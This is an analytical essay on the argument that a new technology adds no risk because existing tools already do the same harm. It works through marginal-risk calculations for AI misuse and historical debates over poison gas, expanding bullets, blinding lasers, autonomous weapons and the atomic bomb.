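# The argument that a new technology adds no risk because existing tools already do the same harm, in weapons and AI debates

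## What the argument claims and how added risk is calculated

People who defend a new technology often argue that it adds no risk because older tools already do the same harm. Defenders of poison gas compared it with artillery shells, and defenders of the atomic bomb compared it with the firebombing of cities. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), they usually compare a new model with a search engine, a textbook or an AI model that someone else has already released. Governments use the argument when deciding whether to restrict a technology, and companies use it when deciding how many safeguards a product needs. Its conclusion is sometimes correct, depending on several facts about the older tool and the people who would use the new one. Those who make the argument usually mention only one or two of these facts.

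Pearl made a typical statement of the argument in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (July 2026). According to a news report Pearl discussed, members of the jihadist group Boko Haram asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl wrote that a reputable book on riding would probably have helped them as well, "no AI needed". Google and OpenAI gave similar answers to the New York Times, whose investigation The Star reprinted as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). A Google spokesperson said the company's biology experts had judged the information in one set of conversations to be publicly available and not harmful. An OpenAI spokesperson said that, according to public reports, a physician whom Indian police accused of trying to extract the poison ricin had sought information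 already accessible online.

Two policy documents from June 2025 turned the comparison into a test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It describes the risks that most warrant a safety framework, which is an AI company's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Such a risk should be severe, credible, and either fast or hard to reverse. The model should also be more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools" such as search engines. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the second document, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in the month he vetoed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill. It similarly recommended that policymakers ask whether AI models bring risks beyond the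 levels that society is accustomed to from earlier technologies, again with search engines as the example.

Both documents raise the question of whether AI adds risk, without asserting that it adds none, and their wording affects what counts as an answer. "Similarly effective" suggests comparing one use with another. But the Forum's own example of a risk that passes the test is a model that lets low-skilled people build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before. More people can make the weapons in that example, even though the weapons themselves may be no more effective. The California wording creates a different problem, because people can be accustomed to a risk that nobody has measured.

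### Four versions of the claim

People use the comparison with existing tools to make four different claims, which support different conclusions.

The same-harm claim is that a new tool adds no meaningful risk because an existing tool already does the same harm. Pearl's remark about the motorcycle book is an example. If the claim is true, restricting the new tool prevents little or nothing.

The will-not-be-used claim is that attackers will ignore the new tool because an existing one serves them better. For example, someone might argue that a terrorist who can get explosives will not bother with a pathogen. If so, the new tool's dangers will stay theoretical, however large they are. This claim needs different evidence from the same-harm claim. If many attackers adopt the new tool, the will-not-be-used claim is false, but the same-harm claim may still be true, because those attackers may have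 switched tools without doing more harm.

The not-needed claim is that nobody should build the new tool because existing ones already do its job. For example, someone might argue that an air force able to destroy a city with ordinary bombs doesn't need an atomic bomb. A supporter and an opponent of a new weapon can therefore agree that it does only what older weapons do, but draw opposite conclusions about whether to build it.

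The already-available claim is that one more supplier adds no risk because others already supply an equivalent. According to the Frontier Model Forum, two companies had written versions of it into their safety frameworks by mid-2025. Under its framework, OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if another company had released a similarly capable system without comparable protections, provided it confirmed that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google could adjust security levels for a model whose capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of widely available models, provided those models had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. The claim applies only to the next supplier, so it does not show whether the first supplier's release was safe or whether the technology as a whole is safe.

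### Absolute risk, marginal risk, baseline and uplift

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies this definition to AI. It draws on an international standard and on a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, who described a risk by what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected harm, so a one-in-ten chance of 50 deaths is an expected harm of 5 deaths. Absolute risk is the total expected harm in a situation, whichever tools cause it.

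Marginal risk is the difference in expected harm between the world with the new tool and a chosen baseline without it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, defines it as the extent to which releasing a model "counterfactually increases risk" beyond that from existing models or other technologies, compared with what would have happened without the release. The term is now common, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls it a central concept in many analyses. The phrase "existing models or other technologies" covers two baselines, a world without modern AI and a world that already contains rival models. The same release can look risky against one and harmless against the other.

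Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the new tool than with existing ones. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as one that compares people who have an AI system with people who have only existing tools, such as the internet. Marginal risk differs from uplift because it concerns harm in the world rather than performance on a task. A small uplift can add a great deal of risk if it reaches many people who are close to succeeding, while a large one adds none if no attacker wants to perform the task.

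Without a baseline for comparison, every technology gets blamed for harms that already existed. *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI on OpenAI's 2023 model, notes that web search and spreadsheets could also help people plan an attack, yet Excel rarely appears in headlines about biological weapons. Counting the attackers who had used a spreadsheet would turn up some, but it would not show whether spreadsheets make attacks more common. Rules based on that kind of evidence slow down useful work without reducing the harm. Critics of a technology need the comparison as much as its defenders do, because to show that AI has made an attack more likely, they have to say how likely it was before.

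### The premises

Written out in full, the same-harm claim rests on five premises:

1. The existing tool does the same harm as the new one, in kind and in size.
2. The same people can use both tools.
3. People who use the new tool would otherwise have used the old one.
4. The amount of use and the working of defences stay the same.
5. The baseline is the right one.

If all five hold, the new tool adds no risk. Concluding that there is no reason to restrict it requires a further step.

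Public statements of the claim mostly address the first premise and leave the others unstated. When a company answers that a chatbot gave only public information, it implies the second premise, that anyone could have found the same information. But people differ in their ability to find and understand public information. In its 2023 safety document for GPT-4, quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, OpenAI named as a key driver of risk the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information", which shortens the time users spend on research. By that account, a tool can add risk even when the information it delivers is public.

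The third and fourth premises are similar, but one can be false while the other is true. If a new hacking tool attracts only people who already used an older one, but lets each of them attack ten times as often, the number of attacks rises tenfold. Defences that work against the old tool may also fail against the new one. A mail filter that recognises the old tool's messages may miss the new tool's, and an office that can investigate 20 reports a week may be unable to keep up when it receives 200, even if the reports are of a familiar kind.

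Moving from "no added risk" to "no reason to restrict" assumes that added risk is the only ground for a restriction. Added risk does not by itself justify a restriction either, because the tool's benefits may outweigh it. In that case, the argument for restriction is weak even though the same-harm claim is false. A defender who relies on those benefits is making a different argument and should not need to claim that the added risk is zero.

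### The calculation

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give a formula that shows what each premise contributes. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They begin with three quantities that are standard in other industries: how often someone or something sets off a chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm follows. For deliberate misuse they split the first quantity in two, because AI can give more people a reason to attack and can also let each attacker work faster. The result has four factors:

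*expected harm per year = capable people × attempts per person per year × chance of success × harm per success*

Marginal risk is this product with the new tool minus the same product in the baseline.

In an invented example, an existing tool allows 1,000 people to carry out a certain kind of attack. Each makes an average of 0.001 attempts a year, so together they make one attempt a year. An attempt has a 10% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 50 people. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.10 × 50, or 5 deaths a year.

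Now suppose a new tool has the same 10% success rate and the same 50 deaths per success, but is easier to use, so 100,000 people can carry out the attack. If they try at the same rate per person as the original group, there are 100 attempts and 500 expected deaths a year. The marginal risk is 495 deaths a year. A defender of the new tool could truthfully say that it is no worse per use than the old one, and could support this with careful tests of both. The claim that it adds no risk would still be false, because the second premise fails, and tests of single uses would not reveal that.

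| Situation | Capable people | Attempts per person per year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tool | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| New tool, same users and same habits | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| New tool, wider access | 100,000 | 0.001 | 10% | 50 | 500 |
| New tool, each factor up by a fifth | 1,200 | 0.0012 | 12% | 60 | 10.4 |

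In the last row, four factors each rise by a fifth. Because the factors multiply, expected harm slightly more than doubles. A study of only one factor might well miss an increase that small.

The 99,000 newcomers in the example may be less determined than the original 1,000, and they are probably less skilled. If they succeed only 1% of the time, their 99 attempts a year would cause 49.5 expected deaths. Adding the original group's 5 brings the total to 54.5. The yearly total rises almost elevenfold, even though expected deaths per attempt fall from 5 to about half a death. So a new tool can do less harm per use than the old one and still add a large risk.

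How often newcomers would try to cause harm matters just as much, but is harder to estimate. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, said terrorism is rare because most people do not want to commit it. Those who do rarely have the biological expertise to make a lethal weapon. It could be that most people who gain the ability are harmless, which would keep the attempt rate low. But lack of skill could also have been holding back the few people with a motive, in which case a tool that supplies the skill would help the people most likely to use it for harm. The total number of people who gain access does not show which is true.

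### When the added risk is zero

The same-harm claim can be right under the same formula. Suppose that 100,000 people could carry out the attack before the new tool appeared, because any public library holds the instructions. With the same attempt rate, success rate and deaths per success, the baseline is 500 deaths a year. If every attacker switches to the new tool without attacking more often or more successfully, the expected harm stays at 500 deaths a year and the marginal risk is zero. This is full substitution, meaning that people use one tool in place of another and total use does not rise. Banning the new tool would not reduce deaths, because its users would go back to the library instructions.

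The new tool in this case is identical to the one that added 495 deaths a year, and only the facts about the old tool have changed. Even a thorough examination of the new tool alone therefore cannot establish its marginal risk. The absolute risk is still 500 deaths a year, which may be a strong reason to act against the attack itself by means that work whichever tool people choose.

Most real cases probably lie between the extremes. When both tools do equal harm per attempt, the marginal risk is the number of attempts with the new tool that would not otherwise have happened, multiplied by the expected harm per attempt. If half of the 100 yearly attempts would have happened anyway, the new tool adds 250 deaths a year. The marginal risk can also be negative, because expected harm would fall if attackers switched to a tool that failed more often or that the police could trace more easily.

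Some uses of AI come close to full substitution by design. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, for an AI system that helps an organisation evaluate tenders. In 200 synthetic cases, a human working with the AI made inconsistent decisions at a rate 0.2% lower than two humans working together. The same organisation runs both processes, and the number of tenders presumably does not depend on who evaluates them, so a comparison per decision is close to a comparison of total harm. The result is better evidence that the two processes perform about the same than that the one with AI is slightly better. It also measures consistency without known correct answers, so both pairs could be consistently wrong.

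### What is known about the four factors

Few such numbers exist for the misuse of AI, and the most detailed attempt to estimate them concerns cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the four-factor formula to nine types of attack. For each type, they first estimated a baseline with little or no use of AI, drawing on incident data, past cases and expert review. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had AI systems of a given ability. Nine security experts supplied the second set of estimates for one type of attack, and language models simulating experts supplied them for the rest.

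With the best AI systems of the time, expected harm was above the baseline for seven of the nine types. The modellers attributed the increase partly to a higher chance of success, partly to more attacks, and partly to the ability to reach larger or better defended victims. Comparing one AI-assisted attack with one ordinary attack would have missed part of this increase. The figures are tentative, and the modellers advise against basing decisions on the exact values. The disagreement among the human experts may be more informative. Their estimates of quantities, such as the numbers of attackers and attempts, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, and a "no worse per use" comparison leaves those two numbers out.

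Outsiders can seldom check a company's claim against the company's own figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies, found that none published probability or severity scores for its risk models. A company may have good reasons to say its model adds little risk, but readers of its framework cannot see which of the four factors it estimated and which it assumed to be constant.

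The formula suits deliberate misuse, where human attackers already had other tools. Murray and colleagues note that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline of the usual kind, so anyone arguing that the system adds no risk has no existing tool to point to. The formula also needs a single unit of harm. The invented example counts deaths, and the cyberattack models count dollars of economic damage. If a new weapon blinds people where the old one killed them, somebody has to decide how blindness compares with death before subtracting one harm from the other.

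## Is the harm the same in kind? Poison gas, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

Diplomats had to make this kind of comparison in 1899, when Russia asked the 26 countries at the Hague peace conference to give up shells that spread suffocating gas. In the naval subcommittee, Captain Alfred Mahan of the United States, a well-known writer on sea power, cast the only vote against the proposal. Holls (1900), a member of the same delegation, recorded Mahan's reasons in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*.

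Mahan said that no such shell was in practical use, so the delegates would be voting without knowing its effects. He added that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, and that armed forces now used both "without scruple". Every delegate accepted the use of torpedoes, which could sink a warship at midnight and leave four or five hundred men to drown, with almost no chance of escape. Mahan therefore thought it "illogical and not demonstrably humane, to be tender about asphyxiating men with gas".

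Mahan's comparison is hard to fault as an account of how the victims die, since drowning is also a death by suffocation. Most of the replies raised other objections. According to *The Two Hague Conferences*, a history written soon after the second conference in 1907, delegates likened gas shells to the poisoning of drinking water and said that such shells, fired into a besieged city, would kill more civilians than ordinary ones. Andrew White, who led the US delegation, found the point about civilians persuasive. He wrote in his diary that gas bombs might kill vast numbers of women and children in towns, while navies used torpedoes only against military targets. White could agree with Mahan about what suffocation does to a person and still disagree that the two weapons did the same harm, because he also considered who the victims would be.

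Mahan gave the lack of tests as a reason to wait, but it also weakened his comparison of gas shells with torpedoes. If nobody knew what a gas shell would do, he could not know that it would be no worse than a torpedo.

Every delegation except the American and the British signed the ban, and Britain joined in 1907. But the ban, the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, covered only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread such gases. In April 1915, German troops at Ypres, in Belgium, released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it. Germany argued that the ban did not apply because the gas had not come from a projectile (Mattox, 2020, *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*).

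### Expanding bullets

At the same conference Britain defended the dum-dum bullet, which has a partly exposed lead tip that spreads on impact and makes a wider wound. European armies had recently changed to narrow bullets with a full metal jacket. Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate, said these did not reliably stop an attacker. He reported that a man hit by five of them in one of Britain's small wars in India had walked a considerable distance to a British hospital. The old musket ball had been 20 millimetres wide, later rifle bullets were 14 and 12, and the new bullet was 8. Nobody had objected to the older, wider ones on humanitarian grounds. By Ardagh's account, the dum-dum only restored part of the effect that the army had lost by changing to narrower bullets.

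Ardagh was comparing the dum-dum with bullets that his army had already retired. The comparison is reasonable if a bullet's width determines how severe the wound is, but it may not. Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, cites the surgeon Alexander Ogston, who defended the British bullet but held that speed and weight caused most of the damage. The new rifles fired bullets at much higher speeds than the old ones. The British government said its own experiments had found the wounds no more severe than those from earlier rifles.

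The evidence on the other side was weaker. Opponents of the dum-dum relied on tests at Tübingen in Germany, which used bullets with far more exposed lead. Captain William Crozier, a US army delegate, complained that the conference was condemning a bullet without proof. He proposed banning any bullet that wounded a man more than necessary to put him out of action. He warned that a ban on expansion alone would leave designers free to make a bullet that turned end over end inside the body. The committee voted twenty to two to keep its original wording. In 1914 a writer in the British Medical Journal, whom Chas quotes, described a new German pointed bullet that tended to tumble inside the body, with grievous results.

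Crozier's warning applies to any judgement about kinds of harm. The conference defined the forbidden kind of harm by its mechanism, but a different mechanism could produce an equally bad wound. A definition by effect would have covered both bullets, though officers would then have had to agree on how much wounding was necessary.

### Poison gas after the First World War

By 1918 both sides had used gas for years, so people could argue from experience. Winston Churchill, then Britain's war secretary, repeated Mahan's argument in May 1919. In *Churchill's 1919 War Office Memorandum* he called it "sheer affectation" to tear a man with a shell fragment but hesitate to make his eyes water with tear gas. He was comparing one of the worst effects of a shell with the mildest effect of a gas. In the next sentence he recommended using "poisoned gas against uncivilised tribes", though he added that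 it need not be the deadliest kind.

Langworth (2013) defends Churchill by arguing that Churchill meant tear gas and confused matters by using a broader term. But Langworth also reports that in 1920 Churchill urged the air force to continue experiments with gas bombs, especially mustard gas, which blisters the skin and can injure the lungs. An argument for using tear gas does not also justify mustard gas without further evidence.

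In *Callinicus* (1925), a defence of chemical warfare, the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane divided the weapons of the First World War by their effects and gave figures for several of them. Mustard gas caused 150,000 casualties in the British army, of whom fewer than 4,000 died and about 700 became permanently unfit. The chlorine and phosgene clouds of 1915 and 1916 killed at least a quarter of their British casualties. Haldane thought politicians had condemned all gas because they knew only about those early clouds. *Reconsidering Poison Gas as a Weapon* (1925), a summary of his case in the magazine Current Opinion, gives one death for every three men put out of action by shells.

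| Weapon | Share of casualties who died, by Haldane's account | Harm that the share leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mustard gas | about 1 in 40 | Blisters that could last for weeks |
| Chlorine and phosgene clouds | at least 1 in 4 | Many of the dying struggled for breath for days |
| Arsenic smokes | no figure, but most victims recovered within two days | Pain and mental distress that drove some soldiers to attempt suicide |
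| Shells | about 1 in 3 | Infected wounds, which Haldane considered worse than gas poisoning |

Mattox quotes a general measure of how humane a weapon is, proposed in 1928 by Colonel Harry Gilchrist, who wrote the US Army's official comparison of casualties from the First World War. Gilchrist compared weapons by the suffering they caused at the time of injury, their permanent after-effects, and the percentage of the injured who died.

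These measures can rank the same weapons differently. By share of deaths, mustard gas was about thirteen times less lethal than shells, while the early gas clouds were nearly as lethal. The arsenic smokes might rank worst by suffering at the time of injury, although they left hardly anyone a permanent invalid. Gilchrist's definition gives no weights for combining the three measures, so people who accept it can still disagree about whether gas was worse than shellfire.

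Defenders of gas relied mostly on the death rate. According to Mattox, gas caused about 1.29 million casualties in the war, of whom about 93% survived and roughly 90,000 died. About 12% were permanently disabled, a much higher share than the one in 200 that Haldane gave for British mustard gas casualties. The two figures cover different gases and armies, and probably use different definitions of disability, so both could be correct.

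A weapon with a low death rate can still kill many people. Suppose that shelling injures 300 men, of whom 100 die, and that a gas attack injures 4,000, of whom 100 die. The gas kills one in 40 of its casualties and the shelling one in three, but the gas kills just as many men and leaves 3,700 more injured survivors. A weapon that causes many mild injuries can therefore look more humane by this measure without killing fewer people.

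Haldane's figure of one death in 40 for mustard gas also depended on respirators, which British soldiers already had when Germany introduced the gas in 1917. Haldane wrote that occupying heavily contaminated ground without a mask meant death. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what the gas would have done to civilians, or to the tribesmen in Churchill's memorandum.

Gilchrist also valued the low death rate for a military reason. He estimated that each wounded man needed four or five others to care for him, so a weapon that wounded could burden an enemy more than one that killed. The low death rate was therefore used to support claims that gas was both merciful and effective.

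### Why armies used gas as well as shells

The comparison with shells assumes that a soldier injured by gas would otherwise have been hit by a shell. The German commanders who introduced gas did not see gas and shells as interchangeable. Erich von Falkenhayn, then chief of the general staff, wrote that ordinary weapons "often failed completely" against trenches, and that Germany needed a superior weapon.

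A 1936 U.S. Naval Institute article explains how gas differs from high explosive. A high-explosive shell bursts on contact and sends most of its energy upward, while a heavy gas flows along the ground, sinks into a trench and drives the men out. Gas also forced soldiers to wear masks, which slowed and tired them. It therefore made guns more effective, because men who left a trench or moved slowly in masks were easier to hit. Some deaths that armies recorded as shell or bullet wounds may have been partly due to gas.

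Not all of the 90,000 gas deaths were additional, because some of the victims would have died in other ways, though nobody can say how many. But armies used gas and shelling against the same men, so asking only whether it is better to be gassed or shelled leaves out the usual case, in which a soldier faced both.

Soldiers also reacted differently to gas than to other weapons. Ernest Shepard, a British sergeant major who survived an early attack at Ypres, wrote that his men had "died like rats in a trap". He said he would have minded such losses less in actual fighting, and that his regiment would now take no prisoners. If the men acted on that, gas led indirectly to the killing of prisoners, a harm that would not appear in a study of wounds.

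Haldane's experience was different. He had been wounded and buried alive, and had several times breathed gas in peacetime until he lost consciousness. He called the discomfort of his other experiences negligible compared with that of an infected shell wound. His testimony is useful because he had experienced both gas and a shell wound, but unlike Shepard's men, he was a scientist who understood what was happening to him. Haldane acknowledged the "extreme terror" that gas caused among people without his education. Gas may often have hurt less than a shell wound but frightened soldiers more.

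Armies developed and stockpiled far deadlier gases between the wars, and in 1936 German chemists discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, which can kill within minutes. Churchill had told Parliament in 1932 that there was "no logical distinction" between a festering shell wound and a burn from corrosive gas. Even if he was right about the gases of 1918, his comparison did not account for tabun, which would also have counted as gas.

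### Blinding lasers

The argument about mercy came up again in 1995, when governments meeting in Vienna agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. They added the ban to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm people indiscriminately. Opponents of the ban asked how blinding a soldier could be worse than killing him, which the laws of war allowed.

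Most wounded soldiers survive, so death is usually the wrong alternative to compare with blindness. By Haldane's figure, shells kill about 33 of every 100 men they put out of action. The other 67 survive, and most of them can still see. A laser that worked as designed would kill none of the 100 and blind nearly all of them. Someone who considers death far worse than blindness may still prefer the laser, but has to count the men it would blind who would otherwise have survived with their sight.

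Armies would also have carried lasers alongside their rifles, much as they had fired gas alongside shells. A blinded soldier cannot easily take cover or shoot back, so an enemy could blind him and then kill him, in which case the laser would not have spared his life.

Permanence was important too. Haldane described a German attack in the Argonne region of France in 1915, in which tear gas temporarily blinded about 2,400 French soldiers. The Germans disarmed and captured them, almost all unwounded. He considered tear gas the most humane weapon ever invented. The 1995 ban applies only to lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so someone could support it and still agree with Haldane about tear gas.

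The ban probably passed for practical reasons as much as moral ones. Hardly any army had such lasers in service, and the text still allowed lasers for measuring distances and guiding weapons. If cheap portable models had spread, every country's troops would have been at risk. The Red Cross had spent years gathering medical and legal evidence, and the United States, which had been developing such weapons, dropped its opposition shortly before the conference. Chas describes a similar calculation in 1899, when few armies besides Britain's used expanding bullets in combat and the others gave up little by banning them. A successful ban is therefore weak evidence that governments judged the new harm to be worse than the old one.

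### Autonomous weapons

Governments are now discussing autonomous weapons under the same convention. Once someone activates such a weapon, it uses sensor data and a stored description of what to hit to select and attack targets without further human approval. The person who operates it may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

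Those who see nothing new in this can point to weapons that armed forces have used for decades. A sea mine explodes under whichever ship touches it. A homing missile steers itself towards heat or a radar reflection after launch, and automatic guns on warships shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could. Human soldiers also misidentify targets, panic and take revenge, as Shepard's regiment said it would, whereas a machine has no motive for revenge. The laws of war already require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whichever weapon they use. Russia has long argued that no new treaty is necessary.

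The comparison with older systems is accurate but incomplete. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), a statement by a group that campaigns for a treaty, accepts that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, but says armed forces have used only certain types, for limited periods and in limited areas and settings. A ship's gun that fires at fast objects approaching over open water chooses its own targets, but it seldom has to tell a civilian from a soldier. An autonomous drone that searches a city for people may have to do so many times an hour, and its mistakes would be more likely to harm civilians.

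Mines are a poor precedent for arguing against new rules. Governments at the 1907 Hague conference restricted them because they go on working without human control. The Chinese delegates reported that two years after the Russo-Japanese War their ships were still clearing stray mines, which had killed five or six hundred Chinese citizens. The conference agreed that a floating mine must become harmless within an hour after its user loses control of it, and an anchored mine as soon as it breaks loose. Britain also wanted limits on where navies could lay anchored mines, but did not get them. Most countries later joined a 1997 treaty that bans landmines designed to kill or injure people.

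The argument from human error is harder to assess. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do in the same situations, that would be a strong reason to use them. But a fair test needs records of who or what chose each target, and A News notes that public information often does not show how far humans were involved in an attack. Results from one setting also might not hold in another, since a system that recognises tanks in a desert may do badly among lorries in a town.

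Some of the required judgements also involve more than recognising a target. To decide whether an attack is proportionate, a commander weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and both can change within minutes. The International Committee of the Red Cross contrasts autonomous weapons, which can be unpredictable, with a bullet, whose path is predictable. Commanders who fire long-range missiles also rely on predictions, so this is partly a difference of degree. The longer a weapon searches and the larger the area it covers, the less its commander can know about the attacks it will make. This is a good argument for limiting search time and area, but a weaker one for banning all such weapons.

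Existing law does address accountability for autonomous weapons. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the Red Cross quoted in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026), said that the commander remains responsible for the lawful use of force and that nobody can hold a machine accountable. But if a commander tests a system properly and uses it as instructed, and it still attacks a bus, the commander may not have committed a crime, and there is no soldier whose decision a court could examine. Similar gaps in accountability exist when a missile malfunctions, but they would probably become more common if machines made more of the decisions.

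Hinds also made an objection that does not depend on error rates. She said that an algorithm determining life and death was a fundamental ethical concern, and that better technology could not fix it. On this view, the way a weapon reaches the decision to kill is part of the harm, so a lower civilian death toll does not answer the objection. People who count only deaths and injuries would not see the objection as a reason for a ban. The two sides can agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether it does the same harm as a human soldier.

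### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The countries that belong to the convention have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. On November 21, 2026, their review conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years working on an international instrument. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference used the word "develop" in the mandate because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

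About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year discussion of non-binding guidelines. All 128 member states must agree before the convention can adopt anything. The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. That proposal could leave a ship's missile defences legal, so someone can accept that automatic defences are useful and still support the treaty.

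### Accepting both weapons or rejecting both

If two weapons do the same harm, that is a reason to treat them alike, but it does not settle whether to allow both or ban both. Mahan wanted both gas shells and torpedoes to stay legal. But the 1899 conference also considered a Russian proposal to ban submarine torpedo boats, which ten countries supported and nine opposed in committee. A delegate who found Mahan's comparison convincing could have voted to ban both gas shells and submarine torpedo boats.

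People drew opposite conclusions about expanding bullets from similar reasoning. Some Europeans excused dum-dums in colonial wars while opposing them in Europe. Two British medical writers whom Chas quotes, Hamilton and Barker, replied that if armies could use the bullets on "black" men, it could not be wrong to use them on "white" ones. They were defending the bullet, but their point about equal treatment could just as well have supported banning it everywhere. Ogston thought the distinction between bullets mattered little for another reason, calling all modern bullets "a disgrace to our species".

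To choose between the two conclusions, people have to judge the older weapon on its merits, but they may accept it just because it is familiar. During the Second World War, Churchill asked his staff to study the use of gas against Germany. He wrote that in the previous war everybody had used gas without complaint from moralists, while the bombing of open cities had been forbidden. Now, he wrote, everybody bombed cities "as a matter of course". He treated the acceptance of city bombing as a reason to accept gas, but it could equally have been a reason to reconsider the bombing. The same choice arose when people compared the atomic bomb with firebombing.

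People do not always come to accept a weapon as it becomes familiar. The Naval Institute's 1936 article noted that people had condemned bows and muskets before accepting them, and predicted that countries would go on using gas. Yet neither Germany nor the Western Allies used lethal gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, and a 1993 treaty banned chemical weapons altogether, while explosive shells remain legal. Mattox suggests that the great powers gave up gas largely because it was more trouble than it was worth, since it depended on the weather, endangered the troops who handled it and did much less to an enemy with good protective equipment. Governments can therefore have a practical reason to ban one of two equally harmful weapons if they need it less than the other. That reason is much weaker for autonomous weapons, which several of the countries opposed to binding rules are developing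 for their own forces.

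## Is the harm the same in size? Atomic bombs compared with firebombing

Atomic bombs are easier to compare with ordinary bombs than gas is with shells, because apart from radiation both kinds of bomb harm people by fire, blast and falling buildings, and investigators can count the dead and measure the ruins. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) estimated that causing the same damage and casualties at Hiroshima with ordinary weapons would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying 1,200 tons of incendiary bombs, 400 tons of high explosive and 500 tons of fragmentation bombs, which scatter metal splinters to kill people. Nagasaki would have taken 125 B-29s with 1,200 tons of bombs.

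The conventional raids needed to match the atomic bombs' damage would have been large but not unusual. On the night of March 9, 1945, 279 B-29s burned nearly 16 square miles of Tokyo, and the average raid on a Japanese city used 173. Anyone arguing that the atomic bomb had changed little could therefore cite an official figure.

### How the Survey reached its figures

A second report by the same body, *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (1946), gives the calculation. Using results from tests and from bombing in Europe and the Pacific, the investigators estimated that causing the same physical damage would have taken 1,600 tons of bombs at Hiroshima and 900 at Nagasaki, allowing for misses. Such raids would have killed fewer people than the atomic bombs did, so they added 500 tons of fragmentation bombs at Hiroshima and 300 at Nagasaki. At ten tons per aircraft, the raids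 would have required 210 and 120 B-29s, slightly fewer than in the summary report.

The calculation assumed daylight raids, with the same weather and enemy opposition as on the days of the atomic attacks. That assumption favours the ordinary raid. At Hiroshima the authorities had sounded an alert, then given the all-clear because they saw so few planes, and people had not taken shelter. They would not have given the all-clear if they had seen 220 bombers. If the estimate also assumes that people were in the open, as the casualty figures seem to require, it assumes a level of surprise that an ordinary raid could not have achieved.

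The Survey's own table of results suggests how much this matters.

| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Tokyo, March 9, 1945 | Average of 93 raids on cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 1 | 1 | 279 | 173 |
| Bomb load | 1 atomic bomb | 1 atomic bomb | 1,667 tons | 1,129 tons |
| People per square mile | 35,000 | 65,000 | 130,000 | unknown |
| Square miles destroyed | 4.7 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| Killed and missing | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 83,600 | 1,850 |
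| Deaths per square mile destroyed | 15,000 | 20,000 | 5,300 | 1,000 |

At the rate of the Tokyo raid, about 83 bombers could have destroyed 4.7 square miles, compared with about 450 at the average rate. Killing 70,000 people at the average rate would have taken 38 raids and more than 6,500 bomber flights. That estimate is probably too high for Hiroshima, because many of the raids included in the average hit cities that people had begun to leave. Still, 220 bombers is a reasonable equivalent for the burned buildings but probably a serious underestimate for the deaths.

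### Seversky and Blackett

Alexander de Seversky, who had written a popular book on air power, visited Hiroshima and Nagasaki soon after the war. He told US reporters in Tokyo that flimsy construction explained much of the damage, and that a ten-ton TNT bomb would have done just as much harm to the steel and concrete buildings of an American city. He also compared the atomic bomb with two hundred B-29s carrying ordinary bombs. Time described his statement as "intended to be heartening" and summarised it as the view that the atomic bomb was just another bomb.

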